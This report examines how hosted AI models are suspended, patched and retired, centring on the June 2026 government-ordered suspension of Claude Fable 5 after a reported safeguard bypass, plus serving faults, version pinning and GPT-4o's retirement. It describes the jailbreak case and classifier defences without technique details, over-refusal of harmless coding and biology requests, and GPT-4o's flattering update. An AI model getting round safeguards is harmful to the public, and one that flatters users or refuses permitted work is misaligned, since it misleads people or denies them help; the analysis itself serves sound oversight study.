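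The European Commission is also investigating under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December 2026, the day after a separate EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect.

In January, 35 US attorneys general wrote to xAI asking it to remove the existing images, act against the users responsible and let people on X decide whether Grok could edit their content, according to the U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *Attorney General Gordon C. Rhea Demands Action from xAI* (2026). From 1 August, Minnesota banned apps and websites that make such images, and xAI failed to block the law, as TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reports.

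Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. These were the first lawsuits by US states over the images, according to Reuters, cited in Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images*. The defendants include Musk's SpaceX, which bought xAI in February. Before suing, Virginia asked the companies to sign a formal assurance that they would comply with the law, but they declined. Both states now want courts to order the changes.

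## The worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5, June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic cut off its newest public model, Claude Fable 5, for all users worldwide, less than five hours after the US government ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic withdrew the whole model in one evening, whereas xAI had narrowed Grok's image tool in steps over weeks. Anthropic argued publicly at the time that the reported flaw was too minor to justify the withdrawal.

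Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days earlier, on 9 June, along with Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive cybersecurity. Both models were hosted. Customers could use Fable 5 through Anthropic's apps and API, cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and other companies' products, such as the coding assistant GitHub Copilot.

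### From the order to the cut-off

Amazon researchers had reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The US government learned of the report and issued an export-control directive, which Anthropic received at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). That evening Anthropic announced it was disabling both models for everyone.

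Willison (2026) recorded in a blog post when he lost access. He could still use Fable 5 at 9:01 pm. He then ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The last reply came just before 9:58 pm, and a minute later he got an error message advising him to use Claude Opus 4.8, an older model.

| Eastern time, 12 June | Event | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the order | – |
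| About 8:50 pm | Anthropic posts a notice on its status page | 3 hours 29 minutes |
| 9:01 pm | Willison still has access | 3 hours 40 minutes |
| 9:26 pm | AWS tells customers that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | 4 hours 5 minutes |
| 9:59 pm | Willison's script gets its first error | 4 hours 38 minutes |

The time of the status notice, 8:50 pm, is the least certain. It comes from a copy in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), which gives no time zone, and is correct only if the copy uses Coordinated Universal Time. Willison's script tested one account, so other users may have lost access somewhat earlier or later.

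Anthropic did not explain in either of its posts how it spent the four and a half hours. It probably spent some of that time reading the order, working out whether a narrower response would satisfy it, and telling the companies that resold the model. Willison had quoted Anthropic's announcement by 9:01 pm, so users had almost an hour's public warning before the API stopped responding. That warning did little harm if the flaw was as minor as Anthropic believed, but with a more dangerous flaw, a developer might prefer to cut off access before announcing the suspension.

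Almost no one used Fable 5 after the cut-off was complete, because Anthropic had not published the weights. Anthropic could also review how people had used the model, because it required customers to let it keep their requests and answers for 30 days. It kept them partly to study attempts to get round the safeguards.

### When the cloud companies cut off and restored the model

Anthropic also needed the cloud companies to act. AWS told customers at 9:26 pm that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to a copy of the notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). The notice does not state exactly when AWS stopped serving the model.

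There is less evidence about the suspension on Google's and Microsoft's platforms. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list Fable 5's arrival on 9 June but not its suspension. Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) reports that Microsoft made Claude generally available on its Foundry service on 29 June, while Fable 5 was still suspended. Neither source gives the hour of the cut-off. Anthropic says it suspended access for all users on 12 June, which suggests that Google and Microsoft acted at about the same time as AWS.

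The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Anthropic promised to bring the model back on the three clouds "as quickly as possible". AWS restored it quickly, but only partly at first. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes a successful request at 3:50 pm Japanese time on 1 July (2:50 am in Washington). The model worked through AWS's US route, but requests through the worldwide route failed, and a separate interface could not find the model.

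A Google Cloud forum post from around 30 June said Fable 5 would be "returning soon", but Google's release notes for July and early August do not list its return. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article, says only that customers of all three clouds got the model back soon after 1 July. GitHub announced that it had re-enabled Fable 5 in Copilot in a 1 July post reproduced by TraeAI (2026).

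Mythos 5 followed a different timetable. The government approved its return to a set of US organisations on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls altogether. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for the remaining Glasswing partners, some of them outside the United States.

### Why an order about foreign nationals became a shutdown for everyone

The directive covered any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. American citizens could in principle have kept using both models, but the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

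Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have solved this, because an address shows roughly where someone is and the order applied by citizenship. It covered a French engineer working in Ohio but not an American on holiday in France. Business customers made the problem harder. When a company builds Fable 5 into its own product, Anthropic deals with that company and may know nothing about the person typing. To block only the users the order covered, Anthropic would have had to get every such customer to check its users' citizenship that same evening.

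Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as a "deemed export". McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, argues that the episode confirms that this doctrine covers AI models sold through the cloud. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. A developer with such controls could have kept serving some customers, but it would have had to collect identity documents from millions of people.

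The partial return of Mythos 5 is an example of a narrower restriction. Only a small number of known organisations had used that model, so the government could approve some of them by name. Nobody had a comparable list of users for Fable 5, because it was open to the public.

### The patch and its side effects

Anthropic's fix was a new safety classifier trained to recognise and block the behaviour described in the Amazon report. Anthropic did not say it had retrained Fable 5. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, which answers instead.

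Fable 5 already had cybersecurity classifiers, which Anthropic had set to be cautious. They were meant to block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and some that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last band a "safety margin". It is meant to limit the harm from mistakes, because someone who slips just past the classifier will usually get only an answer from the probably harmless band. As a result, ordinary users have some harmless requests refused. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and the new classifier blocks still more.

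Anthropic says the reported technique now fails in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest it may yield information too vague to help an attacker. McCann says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Department of Commerce, confirmed Anthropic's figure. In its post, Anthropic says only that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

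A 99% block rate is also weaker than it sounds if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a classifier that catches one version of a request will tend to catch similar ones. A hundred blocked requests from one account should also attract attention. But the 99% figure applies to a single technique, and is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block the next one somebody finds.

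Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and promised to refine it. The company did not say how often these false alarms would occur, which matters because harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks. As an invented example, if people made a million routine coding requests a day and the new classifier wrongly flagged one in a hundred more of them than the old one did, 10,000 extra requests a day would go to the older model, perhaps to stop a handful of real attempts. With almost any realistic numbers, most of the blocked requests would come from honest users.

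*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of the return, some users complained that Fable 5 had got worse, citing more restrictions on coding and refusals of basic biology questions. The biology complaints are weak evidence about the patch, because the Amazon report concerned cybersecurity and Fable 5 had had safeguards against some biological requests since its launch. Users who had been without the model for weeks may have been noticing refusals that were already there in June.

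It is also unclear how long the patch took. Anthropic says it moved quickly, but not when it finished the classifier. During the 19 days, it examined the evidence with the government and Amazon, built and tested the classifier, and negotiated the terms of the model's return. The engineering work therefore took at most 19 days, though some of these steps probably overlapped.

### Whether there was a serious flaw

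The government was concerned that people could get round Fable 5's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic says the letter cited national security authorities without giving details, and that officials had provided only verbal evidence by the evening of 12 June. Outsiders therefore have to infer much of the government's reasoning.

A reasonable case for the order begins with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 being the same underlying model. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept that ability from the general public. When someone found a way past them, even though the result was modest, officials could not know within a day or two whether the same approach would lead to something worse. If it did, they could not undo the damage by restricting the model later.

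Anthropic replied that the report revealed nothing dangerous. It tested the same material on weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and many of them could match Fable 5's results. Every model it tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the most serious result in the report. Anthropic said the bypass involved requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. Before the launch, Anthropic, outside organisations and the US and British governments had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and none had found one.

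The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that attackers could get elsewhere anything they lost when Fable 5 was withdrawn. It is weaker evidence about what more determined users might have produced with the technique, because it covers only the results that Amazon reported. Anthropic says its later review with the government and Amazon found that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos 5, which partly addresses that gap. But Anthropic ran the tests and wrote the account, and it was losing business every day that the models stayed off.

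CAISI's view, if Anthropic has reported it correctly, favours the company. The Commerce Department issued the order, and its own testers at CAISI then rated even the old safeguards as extremely strong. But the government lifted the controls only after Anthropic added the new classifier. This could be because the flaw was real and needed repair, or because both sides in the dispute wanted a concession they could point to.

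Most outside criticism focused more on how the government had acted than on whether the flaw was dangerous. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reports that researchers signed open letters demanding the models' return, and that members of Congress from both parties wrote on 18 June asking for the order's legal justification. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, which discloses a connection to Amazon's board, questions whether governments should intervene in releases at all and calls for a predictable process if they do. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants this done through a transparent process set out in statute.

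McCann thinks an earlier dispute was behind the order. In February the Pentagon had moved to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Bad relations may have made officials less inclined to call the company before issuing the order, but they are not evidence that the security concern was a pretext.

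The two sides also applied different standards. Anthropic had warned at launch that some jailbreaks would be found, since it doubts that any developer can prevent them all. If any successful bypass is grounds for withdrawal, every advanced model on the market qualifies, as Anthropic argued. Under a narrower standard that counts only bypasses that give attackers something new, the evidence made public so far does not show that Fable 5 qualified.

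### What customers lost

Customers lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and for most of that time nobody could tell them when it would return. Vercel, which passes developers' requests on to many models, admitted in its notice *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know "if or when" access would come back. Ordinary retirements give customers months to prepare, and AWS promised on its *Claude Fable 5* page that the model would stay available until at least June 2027. McCann notes that businesses in Europe and Asia had no recourse.

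The sudden cut-off also broke software. GitLab's *Duo* (2026), an incident record from a company that makes tools for programmers, reports that everyone who selected Fable 5 in GitLab's chat assistant got errors. The failed requests set off alerts in GitLab's systems, engineers had to remove the model from the product, and users then had to choose another model by hand. At Netlify, another company that relays requests to AI models, staff posted a warning about failing requests at 4:25 am Eastern time on 13 June, more than six hours after Willison's script had stopped working. Netlify marked the incident as resolved on 15 June, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026), although Fable 5 was still suspended everywhere.

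The damage was limited because Anthropic's other models kept running, which left customers a fairly close substitute in Opus 4.8, and because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. GitHub rolled the model out gradually and required business customers to switch it on themselves (GitHub, 2026), so few can have built anything important around it by 12 June. Like Tay and Galactica, Fable 5 is therefore a poor guide to the disruption caused by withdrawing a model that companies have come to rely on.

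Mythos 5's users may have suffered the more serious loss. They were using it to find weaknesses in software before attackers did, and even the US organisations that got it back first went without it for two weeks. The order, which was meant to prevent cyberattacks, took this tool away from defenders. The size of the loss depends on what they would have found in those two weeks, which nobody has measured.

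Fable 5 also came back on tighter terms. Anthropic let subscribers spend up to half their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, later extended to 12 July, and charged separately for use after that. Standard seats for large companies did not include it. These limits were commercial and had no obvious connection to the flaw, but a customer planning to resume work on 1 July had to deal with them as well as the extra refusals. Alex Szabo, a company founder whom McCann quotes, concluded that a model "can now go dark on a government's word" and that customers should write a second model into their contracts.

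### A proposed scale for deciding how fast to respond

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of an agreed way to judge how severe a jailbreak is. It has begun drafting a severity scale with four criteria, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak significantly speeds up even experts |
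| Breadth | It works for a narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

Based on Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the bypass would score low on capability gain and breadth. A government official using the same scale might score it higher by counting what the technique could plausibly lead to as well as what it had produced so far.

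The draft does not explain how to combine the four scores, and the method could change the result. If each criterion runs from 0 to 5, a jailbreak that anyone can find and use for many tasks, but that gives attackers nothing they could not get from a search engine, scores 0, 5, 5 and 5. Adding the scores gives 15 out of 20, which looks alarming. Multiplying them gives zero, which seems closer to the truth, because a technique that adds no capability does little harm however easily it spreads. But multiplication can understate the risk, because a devastating technique known only to one specialist could also score zero until the specialist publishes it.

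The scale is supposed to determine how fast a developer responds. For the most severe class, which would include a jailbreak that attackers were already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary safeguards immediately once it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and paying more attention to outside researchers through a reporting programme on the platform HackerOne. The proposal sets no deadline for confirming a report's severity, so a developer could take days to do so without breaking its promise to act immediately. It also sets no response times for the less severe classes.

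The companies drafting the scale also sell or resell the models it would cover, which gives them a reason to prefer low scores. As a partial check, Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. The scale would be voluntary and would not bind the government, so even if it had existed in June, Anthropic could have given the Amazon report a low score and still received the same order at 5:21 pm.

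## Pinned versions, cloud resellers and customer fine-tunes

Anthropic removed Fable 5 from every platform in one evening by shutting it down for everyone. A hosted model that stays in service can take longer to correct, because customers reach it through many separate services. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update was fairly simple to handle because nearly everyone affected was using ChatGPT, and OpenAI could switch them all itself. Business customers are more scattered. Some use a model name that points to the newest version, and others use a fixed version. Many buy access from a cloud company or have trained their own variant.

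### One model, many services

Google Cloud's aliases for its Gemini models work much like OpenAI's chatgpt-4o-latest, and always point to the latest stable version. The developer removes a fault by pointing the alias to a corrected or older version, and customers get the change without editing any code.

Customers who pin a version rely on the developer not to change it. In its documentation for US government customers, Microsoft says that a generally available model has fixed weights and that security patches to the surrounding software do not affect the model's outputs. Such patches therefore cannot fix flawed outputs. The developer has to release a corrected version, wait for customers to test it and change the model name in their software, and then shut off the old version. It could also put a safety classifier in front of the old version, but that changes some of the answers, which is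 what customers pin a version to avoid.

A model's name does not reliably show which kind of service a customer has. Google lists "gemini-2.5-pro" both as an alias and as the version it points to. The undated name "claude-sonnet-4-5" belongs to the same model as a version dated 29 September 2025, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and Anthropic retired both names on 30 November 2026. Customers who expected the undated name to work as an alias and move them to a newer model would have got errors.

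More copies of a model run on cloud platforms. Anthropic operates the Claude service on Microsoft Foundry, one at AWS and one at Google Cloud. But AWS itself runs Claude on Amazon Bedrock, its main AI platform, and Google runs a second Claude service. On those two, Anthropic can supply a correction or request a removal, but the cloud company has to carry it out. Clouds also divide their services by region, and Microsoft retires models one region at a time. Some cloud customers resell the model inside their own products, so there may be two companies between a user and the developer.

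| What the customer calls | What the developer must do | Who else must act |
|---|---|---|
| Alias | Point the name to a corrected or older version | Nobody |
| Pinned version | Release a corrected version, then shut off the old one | Each customer, by testing and switching |
| Copy run by a cloud company | Supply the correction or request removal | The cloud company, and any customers who pinned the old version |
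| Customer's fine-tune | Correct the base model and allow training on it | The customer, by retraining and retesting |

### Three serving faults at Anthropic, August and September 2025

In August and September 2025, three faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces all three to the systems that run Claude rather than to its weights. Anthropic serves Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each type needs its own software, so the same weights can work well on one group of servers and badly on another.

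The longest-lasting fault was in routing. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for an upcoming feature that would let the model read much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased the number of misrouted requests, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others. About 30% of the people using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, in that period had at least one message misrouted.

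Another fault, a configuration error on 25 August on servers with Google's chips, occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that should have been very unlikely. Answers to questions in English could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious errors.

The last fault came from an attempted repair. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and choosing at random among the likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software for Google's chips sometimes dropped the most probable token because parts of the calculation ran at different levels of numerical precision, and engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code to fix the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. That bug sometimes gave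 completely wrong results, but the same prompt could fail once and work the next time.

| Fault | Began in 2025 | Corrected in 2025 | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Fix first deployed 4 September; complete on Anthropic's platform and Google Cloud by 16 September, and on Bedrock by 18 September | 30 days to first deployment, up to 44 to the last platform |
| Corrupted text | 25 August | Rolled back 2 September | 8 days |
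| Token choice | 25 or 26 August | Rolled back for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and Claude Opus 3 on 12 September | 9 to 18 days |

Anthropic took most of the first month of the routing fault to detect it. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. It does not say when it discovered each fault. Its tests had missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change.

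Anthropic's public notices came before the corrections were complete. On 9 September, *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quoted a notice in which Anthropic said that the routing fault had ended on 4 September and that a fix "has been rolled out". By the postmortem's dates, the rollout may have continued for another week on Anthropic's own platform and nine days on Bedrock. The notice also gave 5 September as the end of the token fault, but three days later Anthropic added to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that the fault had also affected Opus 3. Customers who read the first notice could reasonably have blamed their remaining errors on their own software.

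Separate cloud services got the last routing fix slightly later, but their customers were less exposed to the faults. The corrupted text and the token fault never reached the other companies' platforms. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud. Bedrock customers waited two extra days for the fix but probably saw far fewer bad answers than people using Anthropic directly.

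Pinning a version did not protect users. Anthropic's retirement list shows only one version of Sonnet 4, dated 14 May 2025, so its users were already on fixed weights when the answers got worse. The token fault also affected Opus 3, which dates from early 2024. Pinning keeps a model's weights the same, but the developer can still change the software and chips that run it.

### The many end dates of Claude Sonnet 3.7

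In a planned retirement, different platforms can withdraw the same model months apart. Anthropic told developers on 28 October 2025 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 3.7, and stopped serving it on 19 February 2026. Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations* lists a shutdown date almost three months later. On Bedrock, the date depended on the region.

The main Bedrock date, 28 April, comes from Soracom's customer notice *End of Support for Google Gemini 2.0 Flash, Google Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite*. Snowflake, a data company that lets its customers call Claude, chose the same day and warns in *Cortex model deprecations for April 2026* that requests naming the old model will fail from that date. A May 2026 version of AWS's *Model lifecycle* gives the date for US government regions, and AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives the date for Mumbai and London.

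| Service | Scheduled end of Sonnet 3.7 in 2026 | Days after Anthropic's own date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own services | 19 February | 0 |
| Amazon Bedrock, main date | 28 April | 68 |
| Google Cloud | 11 May | 81 |
| Amazon Bedrock, US government regions | 30 July | 161 |
| Amazon Bedrock, Mumbai and London | 13 November | 267 |

In Mumbai and London, AWS did not move Sonnet 3.7 into its "Legacy" state, which closes a model to new customers, until 10 October. New customers there could presumably still start using the model more than seven months after Anthropic stopped serving it. AWS then gave existing users 34 days in the Legacy state, although it promises at least six months under the same policy.

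For other models, the gap between the developer's and the cloud provider's retirement dates has been wider. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet in July 2025, but AWS scheduled its shutdown in Canada for 27 November 2026, 16 months later. A cloud provider can also retire a model before its developer does. Google Cloud's list gives 1 August 2025 as the shutdown date for Claude 3 Opus, five months before Anthropic retired it.

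The retirement dates don't show how fast the clouds could remove a dangerous model. Anthropic announced the end of Sonnet 3.7 as an ordinary retirement, so the clouds had no reason to hurry. When Anthropic asked AWS to cut off Fable 5, AWS acted within hours. The dates matter more for minor flaws. A developer might decide not to fix a minor flaw in an old model because it will soon retire the model, but the clouds may keep serving it after the developer's own servers stop.

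### How long a version usually lasts

If nobody removes a flawed version early, customers can keep using it until its normal retirement. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) reports the time from release to retirement for 22 models from three providers. The median was 16.4 months and the average 18.7, with a range of 3.9 to 40.3 months. Of the 22 models, 17 lasted less than two years.

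The census is small and may not include every retirement. It leaves out models that are still running, which probably makes the typical lifespan look shorter than it is. Some release dates differ from the day the model first became available on a particular service, and at least one retirement date was a planned date that Google later moved by four days. More importantly, a single lifespan per model cannot describe cases like Sonnet 3.7, which lasted almost nine months longer in some places than in others.

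Even so, as a rough guide, the median suggests that a model launched with a flaw too minor to justify early removal could stay available to pinned customers for well over a year. Its use would fall as they moved to newer models, but the census did not measure use.

### Notice periods and emergency removals

Developers and cloud providers promise notice before retiring a model so that customers have time to test a replacement. The usual notice would keep a dangerous model in service for months, so most of their policies allow faster removal in some cases.

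OpenAI makes an exception when "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". In June 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* also promised as much notice as reasonably possible in such cases. The November version does not include that sentence. Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model on an emergency basis if it has compliance or security issues.

Anthropic's retirement policy has no emergency clause, but the Fable 5 order showed that a model can go offline despite a promise of notice. AWS has one policy for older models, in the Legacy document, and another for models launched on Bedrock from 7 September 2026, in the current version of *Model lifecycle*. Neither has a general emergency clause. But ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms, quotes a clause in AWS's service terms that lets AWS discontinue any Bedrock model "at any time with notice". Google Cloud leaves its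 minimum notice to its general terms of service, which apply only to the products they list.

| Company | Ordinary notice | Faster removal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months; 3 months for specialised and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | For safety or compliance concerns |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for public models | No clause in its retirement policy |
| AWS, newer models | 6 months for most, 45 days for others | With notice of unstated length, according to ConductAtlas; OpenAI's exception covers GPT-6.1 Sol |
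| AWS, older models | At least 6 months, and at least 12 months on Bedrock in total | With notice of unstated length, according to ConductAtlas |
| Google Cloud | About 6 months for five of the six Claude models it lists, 1 month for the other | No clause in its list of partner models |
| Microsoft | At least 60 days in its 2025 policy; 30 days before upgrading a preview | For compliance or security issues |

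These exceptions allow a company to act quickly but do not require it to, and none sets a deadline for removing a flawed model. A chatbot that encourages people's delusions is plainly a safety concern under OpenAI's exception, but it is less obviously a "security" issue under Microsoft's. If the two companies read their terms differently, one could withdraw an OpenAI model while the other keeps offering it. AWS has avoided this problem for GPT-6.1 Sol by adopting OpenAI's terms.

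Ordinary notice periods are not fully reliable either. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice for a model that appears to qualify for six, and OpenAI gives no reason in its list.

A model may remain in use after its shutdown date. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep a model running past that date, and AWS allows private arrangements between a customer and the model's developer. These exceptions make sense when a model is retired because it is old, but if it were withdrawn over a fault, the developer would need to check that nobody still had such an arrangement.

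### Why a fine-tune does not inherit a correction

To make a hosted fine-tune, the host adjusts a base model's weights using examples the customer supplies. If W is the base model's weights and d is the adjustment, the fine-tune's weights are W + d.

If the developer later corrects the base with a change c, the base's weights become W + c, but the fine-tune's weights are still W + d. The fine-tune probably still has the fault, unless the customer's training happened to remove it. Adding the two changes to get W + c + d is not a safe shortcut, because training produced d to work with the old weights, and the two changes may interfere. The customer has to train again from the corrected base and then repeat the tests, since the new training could weaken the correction or lose the behaviour the customer wanted.

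This applies to corrections made in the weights. A new classifier, or a repair to the serving software like Anthropic's in 2025, could help fine-tuned models immediately if the host runs those models through the same systems.

Hosts differ in what they do with fine-tunes when they retire the base model. OpenAI now shuts both down on the same schedule. But when it announced the end of an early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, it said that fine-tunes of that version would be unaffected. It shut down the base version in September 2024 and scheduled the removal of GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tunes for October 2026, so some customers may have had two more years with a fine-tune after its base was retired.

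Microsoft retires fine-tunes in two steps, first ending new training and then ending use. Training normally continues at least until the base model retires, so an existing fine-tune can outlast its base. AWS stops new training once a model enters the Legacy state, but customers who have already made a fine-tune can still create new deployments of it. If the base has a known fault, customers can therefore deploy new copies of the faulty model during its notice period.

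Retraining is also becoming harder. In May 2026 OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to organisations that had never used it, and in July to those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model. From 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will not be able to start new training on the platform. They can keep using their fine-tunes until OpenAI retires the base model, but if OpenAI corrects a fault in a base model after 6 January, they will have no self-serve way to add the correction to their own versions. Their main options will be to keep the flawed fine-tune, try to get the same behaviour from a newer model with instructions, or move to another provider.

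Customers with fine-tunes have a reason to resist a model's withdrawal, because they may lose work they paid for, whereas customers using the standard model can switch by changing the model name. In *With gpt-4o being deprecated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, Ash_Alliants asked what would happen to fine-tunes of GPT-4o, given that OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5. In another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer with fine-tunes of GPT-4.1 mini asked whether the money spent on them would be wasted. Two forum posts cannot show how common this worry is.

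### When pinning helps and when it hurts

The best argument for pinning is that a replacement model can behave very differently, even when the host recommends it. The hosting company Groq recommended OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B as a replacement for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Ku and Siddiqui compared the two models on 50 cases that each had to approve or decline, and the models gave opposite decisions in 19 (38%). Llama approved 23 cases and GPT-OSS only six. The models rarely changed their decisions when given the same case again, so randomness does not explain the gap.

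The comparison has weaknesses. Ku made it with data already collected for another purpose, and the two models ran with different settings. With only 50 cases, the true rate of reversals could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 52%. The models also came from different companies, and a correction to a single model would usually change much less. But a business that uses a model to make decisions has good reason to test any new version before switching, and pinning gives it time to do that.

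Pinning also protects customers from bad updates. Customers who had pinned an earlier GPT-4o, for example, avoided the April 2025 update that made the model flatter users. But pinned customers also miss good updates, so until they switch versions they remain exposed to faults the developer has already corrected.

A short delay in updating gives customers much of the benefit of a long one and does less harm. Suppose a customer makes 1,000 requests a day, and a bad update would harm one request in 100 for five days before the developer rolled it back. Waiting a week would avoid 50 harmful answers. If the update instead fixed a fault that harms one request in 1,000, waiting a week would lead to seven harmful answers, and staying on the old version for a year would lead to 365. These numbers are invented, but the benefit of waiting stops growing once the developer has withdrawn a bad update,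 while the harm from missing a good one keeps growing.

Waiting a week before adopting an update works only if someone finds the fault during that week. If every customer waited and none tested the update, no customer would discover its problems. Some faults also take much longer to appear. Anthropic took more than three weeks to begin investigating its routing fault, although pinning could not have prevented that fault.

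The right delay also depends on what the update fixes. A business can reasonably take a month to test a version that writes slightly better summaries, but a correction for a model that gives dangerous medical advice should go out as soon as possible, even if it breaks some software. The business may wait too long, because it has to deal with any broken software itself, while much of the harm from the old model falls on users, who usually do not know which version they are talking to.

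Developers could make it easier to decide when to leave a pinned version by clearly marking urgent corrections. OpenAI already lets customers' software look up a model's shutdown date. A similar lookup for known faults would let a business keep its pinned version through routine upgrades but switch quickly when that version is dangerous.

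## The attempts to retire GPT-4o, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Business customers who pin a model version usually get months of notice. So many ChatGPT users objected that OpenAI promised the next day to bring the model back, and it did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for another six months.

OpenAI had already rolled back GPT-4o's flattering April 2025 update. The model had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), so people had far longer to build habits around it than Anthropic's customers had with Fable 5.

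### Removal and return in August 2025

*The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes the release notes that listed GPT-4o among eight older models to be retired. When an account received GPT-5, it lost access to the old models, and existing conversations reopened in the closest GPT-5 equivalent. OpenAI wanted to simplify ChatGPT by having GPT-5 choose for users, who had previously had to pick from a confusing menu of models.

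Shortly before noon Pacific time on 8 August, Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that OpenAI would "watch usage" to decide how long to support it. The model became available again that weekend through a setting for legacy models, according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT's Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*. On 12 August Altman announced that GPT-4o was in the model menu by default for all paying users, and he promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired it.

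A fault in the replacement probably made the outcry worse. Altman explained in another post from 8 August that the system for choosing between models had broken for part of the previous day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

The reversal was partial, because free users, who are probably the large majority, stayed on GPT-5. If GPT-4o was bad for some of its users, the August change still protected many of them. But the subscribers who asked for GPT-4o back presumably included some of the people most attached to it.

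### Redirecting sensitive conversations

In September 2025 OpenAI began to limit what GPT-4o handled without removing it. According to Wu, it announced on 2 September that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had picked. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on 27 September that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat.

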